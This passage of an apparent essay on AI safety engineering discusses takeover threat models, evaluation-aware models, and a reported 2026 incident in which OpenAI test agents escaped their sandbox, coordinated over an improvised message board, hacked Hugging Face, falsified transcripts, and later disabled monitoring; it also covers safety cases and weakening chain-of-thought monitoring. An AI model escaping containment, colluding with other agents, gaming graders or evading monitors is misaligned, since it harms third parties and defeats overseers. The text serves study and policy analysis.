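Carlsmith has examined how far a society could achieve this. He links the critical try to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability of AI to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four forms of it:

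| Form of advantage | What it would take to overpower humanity | How avoidable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over, without help from other AI agents | People could plausibly avoid this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one agent |
| Coordinated | Several agents choose to act together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
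| Short-term correlated | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between agents does not prevent it |
| Long-term correlated | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term form, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over the world. But the best protection against one powerful system may be several others. A country may need superhuman AI to defend its computers against a superhuman AI hacker, and the hacker and the defenders together might then be able to overpower the country. People can reduce this danger by relying more on ordinary software and other defences that have no goals, and by preventing agents from communicating in ways nobody can monitor.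 Carlsmith thinks it would be difficult to prevent highly superhuman agents from coordinating.

Agents that never communicate could still try to gain power at the same time. A war might give many of them a better chance of succeeding, or one agent's attempt might encourage others. Agents running copies of the same model are a particular worry because they share its faults. A thousand copies guarding each other may be little safer than one, just as three engines serviced by the same mechanics can all lose their oil through the same mistake.

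Society could therefore avoid some critical tries without giving up advanced AI, and removing even one kind would be worthwhile. But if AI agents eventually do most of the defending against other AI agents, people will at some point depend on enough of them being trustworthy.

### How much has to carry over

The argument now comes down to how much of what people learn from safer systems will still hold at a critical try. Suppose that an AI system has ten flaws, each of which would be fatal if it remained at that point. If developers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one in time, and the flaws are independent, the chance that they remove all ten is:

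$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

With a 99% chance for each flaw, it rises to about 90%:

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

Even fixing nine flaws in ten leaves a 65% chance of disaster here, so Yudkowsky can agree that experiments are very valuable and still expect them to fall short.

The average also doesn't show which flaws are hard to find. Suppose eight of the ten appear in weaker systems, where developers have a 99% chance of fixing each, and two appear only near the critical try, where the chance is 50%. The chance of removing all ten is then 23%, and fixing the first eight with certainty would raise it only to 25%. If Christiano is right that researchers can study the late problems early, the two difficult flaws become much more like the other eight.

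Nobody knows how many fatal flaws such a system would have, and there may be none. The model leaves out the possibility that fixing one flaw can introduce another. It also assumes that every remaining flaw is fatal, but monitoring or outside defences might stop the AI from causing a catastrophe. If each flaw that developers missed had only a one in ten chance of causing disaster, even the 90% repair rate would give about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster.

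Unlike failures of backups, these flaws are less dangerous if they are linked. If one method fixes all ten together and works 90% of the time, the chance of removing them all is 90%, compared with 35% for ten independent fixes that each work 90% of the time. A theory that explained why AI systems acquire bad goals could be much more useful than ten separate patches. But everything would then depend on that theory being right, as it did on Boeing's belief about how fast cracks could grow.

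Marks is right that Yudkowsky's post does not establish the numbers, and neither do the replies. The ten-flaw model only shows how sensitive the answer is to those numbers, which have to come from evidence about AI systems themselves.

### AI systems that recognise tests

Between about 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The results were accurate for the test conditions but understated how much the cars polluted on the road. AI safety tests could be similarly misleading if models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, even if no engineer intends this.

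In September 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI for deception, published an experiment with OpenAI. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding important information. Across varied tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

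These tests did not establish how the models behave elsewhere. After the training, the models more often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test, and more often if they did not. Test recognition may therefore explain part of the improvement, and the researchers could not rule this out. Still, some of the improvement may well hold in ordinary use.

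A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic therefore looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, also released in September 2025, for activity associated with recognising artificial situations, and suppressed it. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on what the model writes about itself, but suppressing internal activity can also disrupt a model in other ways.

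By February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, models' ability to recognize tests had become a practical obstacle to evaluating them. Apollo Research had found no blatant misalignment in preliminary tests of an early version. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report*, published the same month, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

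None of this shows that these models have a hidden plan. Many tests are contrived, and a model may have learned that strange stories about unattended passwords call for caution. But the results do mean that a test that finds no bad behavior is weaker evidence of safety. Aircraft engineers never had this problem, because metal cracks at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. Researchers can make tests more realistic, study records of ordinary use and examine a model's internal activity. It is still difficult to test whether a model would take over the world if it could, because the opportunity has to be convincing without being real.

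The results also support the optimists in one respect. Researchers found the problem in systems that could not take over, and could experiment on it. Christiano expected this kind of early warning, but it is not yet a solution.

### Which AI failures allow learning

AI failures differ so much that it makes little sense to ask whether AI as a whole meets the four conditions for learning from failure.

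| Kind of failure | Can people correct it and try again? | Are there enough cases? | Can investigators find the cause in time? | Will the lesson apply to the next system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | Yes | Yes | Often, at least roughly | Often, if the next system is similar |
| Large but recoverable accidents | Yes | Few accidents, perhaps more near misses | Probably, with good records | Uncertain |
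| Loss of control | No | Only failed attempts and laboratory versions | Only beforehand | There may be no next system under human control |
| Gradual harm | At first | Plenty of data, but no distinct accidents | Perhaps only after many years | Only if people can still change course |

Ordinary faults include false answers, bad advice and software that an AI assistant has broken. With hundreds of millions of people using AI, even rare faults turn up quickly. Developers can often change a model's behaviour without fully understanding the cause, as Anthropic did when Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, but they may remove a symptom and leave the cause. Retraining can also bring back an old fault or create a new one, so AI designs are less stable than their frequent small updates suggest.

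One person who replied to Barak wanted developers to show they could bring such faults close to zero before building more capable systems. This would be a reasonable way to check whether trial and error works on the easiest problems. But if models can recognise when they are being tested, a score near zero could mean either that developers had fixed the faults or that the models had learned to avoid them during tests.

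In a large but recoverable accident, an AI agent might break into another company's computers, or an automated system might cut off a region's electricity. Even if thousands of people died, those responsible could still investigate and try again. If the developer keeps and shares its records, investigators may have better evidence than they do after an air crash, because computers can record every action an agent takes. The lessons are most useful when the accident is a smaller version of a worse one. A power cut caused by a programming mistake might lead to better power grids but teach people almost nothing about an AI that deliberately evades control.

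Loss of control in the sense of a critical try fails all four conditions. If people can still switch the AI off and repair the damage, the failure is a recoverable accident, however frightening. Failed attempts would be especially valuable evidence. An AI with only a 10% chance of succeeding might still try, for example because it expected a more capable AI with different goals to replace it, and people could learn from catching it. But an AI that was confident of succeeding later would have reason to wait, so nobody can count on seeing a failed attempt first. For this kind of failure, developers need to get the engineering right the first time, or find some way to ensure that no AI acquires the power to make a critical try.

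People could also gradually lose the ability to correct AI, even if no single system seized control. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another because the AI usually does better than their staff. Each step could be sensible and reversible, but the staff would lose their skills, and after some years there might be nobody left who could run the organisation without the AI or judge whether it was being run well.

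An air crash happens at a known time and leaves a wreck to examine. With gradual harm, there may be no event that prompts an investigation. People can still look for such harm, as they eventually did with DDT and lead, by taking measurements before anyone reports an accident. They might test whether staff can still do their work without AI, or keep some organisations from adopting it as a comparison. Such comparisons become harder to arrange as more organisations adopt AI.

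## How AI incidents are investigated and whether the fixes hold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The accident was large but recoverable, because nobody was hurt and both companies could examine their records and make repairs. Two investigations reported in August, and later events have tested some of the changes OpenAI made.

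### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model that can use tools and work alone for long periods, had to exploit a flaw in a particular program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It relied on a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

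Some of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI.

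The agents reached the internet on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, partly with login details that people had exposed online. Over the next two days they copied private code and more credentials. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

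On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, when its staff found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

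### The warnings before it

Pitot probes had iced up on earlier flights before Flight 447 crashed, and the attack on Hugging Face also had precursors. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and decided the test could continue.

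In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, closed the holes they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that agents were cooperating on a large scale. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

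The July repair removed specific software flaws but left the agents just as inclined to look for new ones. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when the first message board was running. A repair that would be adequate in aviation, such as replacing the pitot probe on an aircraft that lost its airspeed reading, may last only days here because the agents, unlike an aircraft, search for new flaws.

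### What the investigators found

OpenAI attributes the attack to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. The unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing the systems around them. Both behaviors had become more common during training that contributed to the main model in the attack, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

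The outside investigators looked more closely at the agents' aims. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool this check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a check on.

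OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find the solutions, and Hugging Face's own investigators came to a similar view. Which explanation is right affects which remedy would work. Storing the answers more securely would help if the agents were looking for them, but it would do little if the agents already had the answers and were trying to hide how they got them.

### Compared with an air-accident investigation

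A public body like the BEA leads an air-accident investigation, but OpenAI led the investigation of its own accident and invited the outsiders in. They spent six days on its premises and took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned fixes would be effective.

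OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that the report discloses any removals that were important to their conclusions. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. The investigators write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they hid a serious finding, but it would be better if investigators did not need to worry about being invited back.

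In some ways, Wijk and colleagues had better evidence than air-crash investigators get. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, whereas a cockpit recorder captures only what the pilots say aloud. Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

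Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from about 17,600 logged events, but the guardrails on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company instead ran a freely downloadable Chinese model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents had made a command appear to do something other than what it did. The cases they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Aircraft investigators sometimes have to work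 with damaged recorders, but not with recordings altered by the aircraft itself.

### Prosecutors with subpoenas

Air-accident investigators have a legal right to the evidence, but the METR and Redwood investigators had only the access that OpenAI gave them. Only prosecutors have legal powers in this case, and their job is to establish blame.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026, later subpoenaed OpenAI and sued the company on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes OpenAI's subpoena responses as "just a smattering of publicly available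 information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Arizona may become the second state, after California, to go to court. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành*, a Vietnamese news report, says Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal inquiry two days after California sued. The inquiry is into whether agents from OpenAI and other companies broke into banks, and the attorney general has reportedly not decided whether to bring charges.

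These cases may uncover facts that OpenAI would not have volunteered. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 escapes. But a company that expects its incident reports to become evidence against it will word them carefully, which is why Annex 13 keeps blame out of safety investigations. AI has no separate body to which a company could report more freely.

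### Who acts on the findings

OpenAI published a long report with a detailed timeline five weeks after it disclosed the incident, and the outsiders published theirs the same day. BEA's final report on Flight 447 took three years. But OpenAI chose its own remedies. Nobody outside the company had the authority to make recommendations that it had to answer, as under Annex 13, or to order a fix, as EASA did with the pitot probes. A court could eventually order one, because California is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its testing.

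Lessons about ordinary software spread well. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the shared service, about the flaws its agents had exploited and helped it check the repairs. Software engineers have shared information about security flaws in this way for decades. No similar arrangement exists for sharing the finding that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Other developers can read about it in OpenAI's report and decide whether to check their own training.

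Some companies evidently checked their own tests. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters, but the date of a disclosure is weak evidence of whether the August changes worked.

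### Whether the fixes held

OpenAI stopped all work with the research prototype on 25 July. It also reduced its test systems' internet access, began placing risky agents behind two separate layers of network controls, and expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. If a monitor raised a serious alarm and staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI believes these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

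On 20 September, less than four weeks after that report, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's account, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI's systems detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If this is accurate, detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its agents had reached the outside world. But containment had failed again, and the response took four times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed for ruling out a false alarm. The company had written in August that it was still working on a way to end tests automatically when staff did not respond.

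OpenAI then said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the release looks like a regulator grounding an aircraft before it crashes, and it suggests the July attack had changed how OpenAI made decisions. The test results are less encouraging about the training itself, because a newer model still had the kind of fault OpenAI was trying to remove.

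In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), citing the lawsuit. In August OpenAI had written that its safeguards must be independent, so that agents would have to get past all of them. If agents can disable the monitor that watches for escapes, a single capable agent can defeat both the sandbox and the monitor, which is a common-cause failure.

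OpenAI searched millions of old records after July and probably found incidents it would otherwise have missed, so its count of more than 80 does not show that its safety is getting worse. Airlines also discover more unstable landings when they start analysing flight data. Judging the trend would require the number of escapes per thousand test runs, measured the same way before and after the changes, which OpenAI has not published.

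### Good records and short-lived models

Unlike aircraft crash investigators, AI developers can rerun a model in the same situation and change one thing at a time. OpenAI did this after the attack. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the software and instructions from its products. This suggests a simple remedy, although models that recognise tests may behave differently outside them.

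Within hours, developers can also update every copy of a model that they host, whereas the American government took decades to fit new safety devices to its nuclear weapons. But the copies share any faults too. When the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had been using the message board for some hours soon joined in.

Engineers identified the software flaws in the Hugging Face attack quickly and precisely, but it is much harder to find out why a model behaves as it does. The explanation for the agents' behaviour is weaker because it rests mostly on evidence that certain habits became more common during training. To test this explanation, OpenAI could train a similar model without rewarding those habits and see whether it still attacked other systems, but that would be expensive for a large model. Wijk and colleagues, who were outside OpenAI, had no access to the main model, and OpenAI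 said its own researchers could not use it either. Blocking access was sensible, but it prevented the reruns that should make AI accidents easier to investigate than air crashes.

METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies fix the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. By then the model may be out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index, so the lead could easily change hands twice during a four-month investigation. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, eight days after it published its report on Hugging Face.

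The seven-week figure measures how quickly a better model appears from any company, so it is a poor guide to how much the designs change. If a new model is a modest revision of the last, old lessons may still apply, as they do between generations of airliners with stable designs. There is some evidence of continuity. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model, with different later training, took control of the same shared service using files that earlier agents had left behind. The fault was evidently not peculiar to one model, so fixing its cause might help the next one too.

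The test systems also change quickly. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI's researchers often modified internal testing tools without a rigorous security check each time. An inspection of such a system may be out of date within weeks, even if the model hasn't changed. The same article reports that OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work in August, a substantial response if the single source for the figure is right.

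### Reporting laws

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face may fall outside the rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around safeguards can count only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The two claims in California's lawsuit use older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

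New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The EU's duty applies to models that a company has put on the European market, so it is unclear how far it covers a research prototype never meant for release.

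All three laws require companies to notify an authority, but none creates investigators who would go to the company, secure the records and publish their findings.

### An AI investigation board

One proposal is to create a permanent public body for AI accidents, modelled on the NTSB. It could demand records, choose its own questions and publish without the company's approval. The United States tried something similar for computer security in 2022 with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined several major incidents. That board could not compel companies to cooperate, some of its members worked in the industry it reviewed, and the government dismissed all its members in January 2025. A new board would need the legal power to compel cooperation and protection against its members being dismissed in the same way.

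It might also struggle to find staff, since most people who understand these models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. Developers worry about trade secrets, and detailed accounts of an attack could help criminals repeat it. Both are good reasons to withhold some details from the public, but they do not justify letting the company under investigation decide which ones.

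Speed is a more serious problem. The NTSB took about a year to report on the Potomac collision, and an AI company might replace a model several times in that period. A board could publish basic facts within weeks and leave the causes for later, as METR suggests for its own investigations. Compulsory inquiries could also make companies less eager to look for incidents. A board could limit this by investigating only serious cases and letting companies report near misses in confidence, as pilots do.

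In November OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the plan to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the American government and six technology companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can receive unfinished models, source code and training data, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That is far more access than investigators had in August, but Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may still withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

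Neither a national board nor a voluntary agreement would cover every developer. In October the Canadian company Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA. AI has no equivalent of aviation's Annex 13 to determine who investigates an incident involving a Canadian company and a Chinese model.

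## Whether first-time-right methods work for AI

A critical try needs methods that prevent failure, because an investigation comes too late. AI companies have started to borrow several such methods from nuclear weapons and spaceflight, so there is now some evidence of how well they work for AI.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the method comes from safety-critical industries. Safety cases suit nuclear weapons because engineers can reduce the argument to a few testable claims, such as that one part will melt before another.

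*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can argue that advanced AI is safe. The developer describes the AI systems and the setting they will run in, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. It then divides the whole system into subsystems and argues that these are unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, alone or in combination.

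Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair software on its internal network for three months. One unacceptable outcome is that the agent copies itself to a computer outside the company. The company will accept a 0.1% chance of this, which is the figure Clymer and colleagues use as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. Its argument, with made-up numbers, might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Chance that the claim is wrong |
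|---|---|---|
| The agent will not try to copy itself | Tests of its behaviour in many situations | 1 in 10 |
| If it tries, the sandbox will hold | Repeated attempts by experts to break out | 1 in 20 |
| If it gets out, monitors will catch it in time | Trials with staged escapes | 1 in 10 |

If the three failures are independent, the risk is 0.05%, half the limit. But a reviewer might ask whether an agent that can break out of the sandbox can also switch off the monitors. If it could do so half the time, the risk would rise to about 0.28% and the case would fail. Real estimates would rest mostly on judgement, but a reviewer can at least see which claims the conclusion depends on.

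Clymer and colleagues also want evaluators to read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, much as a court hears both sides. The Drell panel's Red Teams had a similar purpose.

The simplest argument for safety is that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. Testers think of ways the model might cause one, design tasks it would have to master first, train it on those tasks and check that it still fails. The UK's AI Security Institute helped write a template for making this argument about hacking. OpenAI can no longer make that argument for GPT-6 Astra, which the company says can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

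For such models, developers can argue that restrictions and monitoring would stop any attempt to cause harm. This argument is closest to weapon safety because it assumes that the model will use its best available strategy. Developers can instead argue that the model will behave well even if nothing stops it, but then they have to account for rare inputs that testers never tried and for models that recognise tests. Clymer and colleagues expect that people may eventually have to rely on trusted AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe. They rated sixteen example safety arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could provide and whether they would work for very powerful AI, and no argument got full marks on all three.

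In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines developers should track how often models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further work, and keep records that agents cannot alter. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

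In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists other elements, including dissents, a complete list of remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks following the guidelines would be a big improvement, but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. Such a broad requirement could stop a careless experiment early, but it could also become routine paperwork, as waivers did for the Shuttle. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Engineers cannot work out from their tests how much risk the public should accept, so somebody also has to set that limit.

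### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Many monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs that it plans to cheat. Clymer and colleagues ranked monitoring and readable reasoning among the three most promising arguments for safety. But in 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

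A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was much harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information, and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Forkast puts the score for this kind of control at 60.9%, up from 16.1%. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary text, so the danger may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning.

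Astra's design may be part of the cause. It can pass information through the same layers of its network repeatedly, which lets it do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

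In the example of the software-repairing agent, the monitors miss one escape in ten. If they missed three in ten because the agent's reasoning had become less readable, the total risk would rise from 0.05% to 0.15%, even if the agent were no more likely to misbehave. That is over the limit. The company could compensate with a stronger sandbox, but only if it noticed that the monitors had become less effective. OpenAI deserves credit for measuring the decline and publishing it.

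The company also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. However, if monitors use a model's reasoning to recognise misbehaviour, a model whose reasoning reveals less will get fewer flags even if it behaves just as badly. Other tests found Astra better at staying within its authorised limits, so some of the improvement is probably real.

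OpenAI's monitoring system inspects activity inside the model as it writes, as well as its written reasoning, and AI investigators follow up on anything suspicious. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. In OpenAI's simulation of July's attack on Hugging Face, an upgraded version would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This is encouraging, though the agents in July could not have adapted to a monitor that did not exist yet.

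*Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year monitoring will very probably no longer be able to do its present job. Even if that is too pessimistic, Astra shows that a monitor's record with one model may not hold for the next. Developers who rely on monitoring would have to retest it and renew the safety case for every new model.

### Calculating the risk

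NASA can estimate how often a valve will fail because engineers have tested and flown many valves. Wisakanto and colleagues try to provide a similar method for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors start with features of an AI system, such as its abilities and knowledge, and work forwards to the harms these might lead to. They also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. Throughout, they follow a workbook and record the reasons for their estimates.

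This resembles Sandia's search for the pathways by which energy could reach a weapon's detonating parts. But Sandia's analysts work through the whole weapon, while the AI method only samples the possible hazards, since nobody could list them all. Most of the probabilities also have to come from judgement. Even a detailed assessment would have missed most of the Shuttle's early risk, and NASA knew far more about how valves and seals fail than anyone knows about how advanced AI fails. The method is likely to be more useful for comparing dangers and finding where experts disagree than for producing a reliable estimate of total risk.

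Max Tegmark, one of the physicists who corrected the collider argument, and his colleagues at MIT want AI companies to calculate a total anyway. They call it the "Compton constant", after the limit attributed to Arthur Compton, and define it as the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, measures how often a weaker AI can successfully supervise a stronger one, and that rate would go into such a calculation.

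The experiments treat supervision as a game between the two systems, with abilities rated on the Elo scale that chess players use. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. Developers could bridge a gap that size in stages, by having a trusted model supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. More stages make each step easier but add chances to fail. Engels calculates the best number of steps. Across a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates are:

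| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, which involves flaws planted in software | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the supervised system is stronger.

These figures are not a Compton constant, because an AI that wins a game against its supervisor has not taken control of anything, and a real developer would also have sandboxes, human reviewers and the rest of society's defences. Real systems might also differ by much less or much more than 400 points. The figures are still informative, because rejecting a safety claim takes far less precision than establishing one. Bethe's colleagues had to show that igniting the atmosphere was practically impossible, but a rough estimate is enough to show that a plan for supervising AI is not safe enough. If the estimated failure rate is about 50%, the plan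 would be unacceptable even if the true rate were a hundred times lower.

### Margins for dangerous abilities

A builder can give a wall a safety margin because the wall's strength and the force against it are measured in the same units. AI companies have tried something similar by setting capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for abilities that could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold for abilities that could create new ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same threshold therefore covers disasters that people could learn from and ones they could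 not.

The margin is the distance between a model's abilities and the threshold, so developers have to test often enough not to overshoot it. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective computing power doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's longer interval at the time. It cited evidence that the ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computing power, and suggested that the risk might change within a threefold increase.

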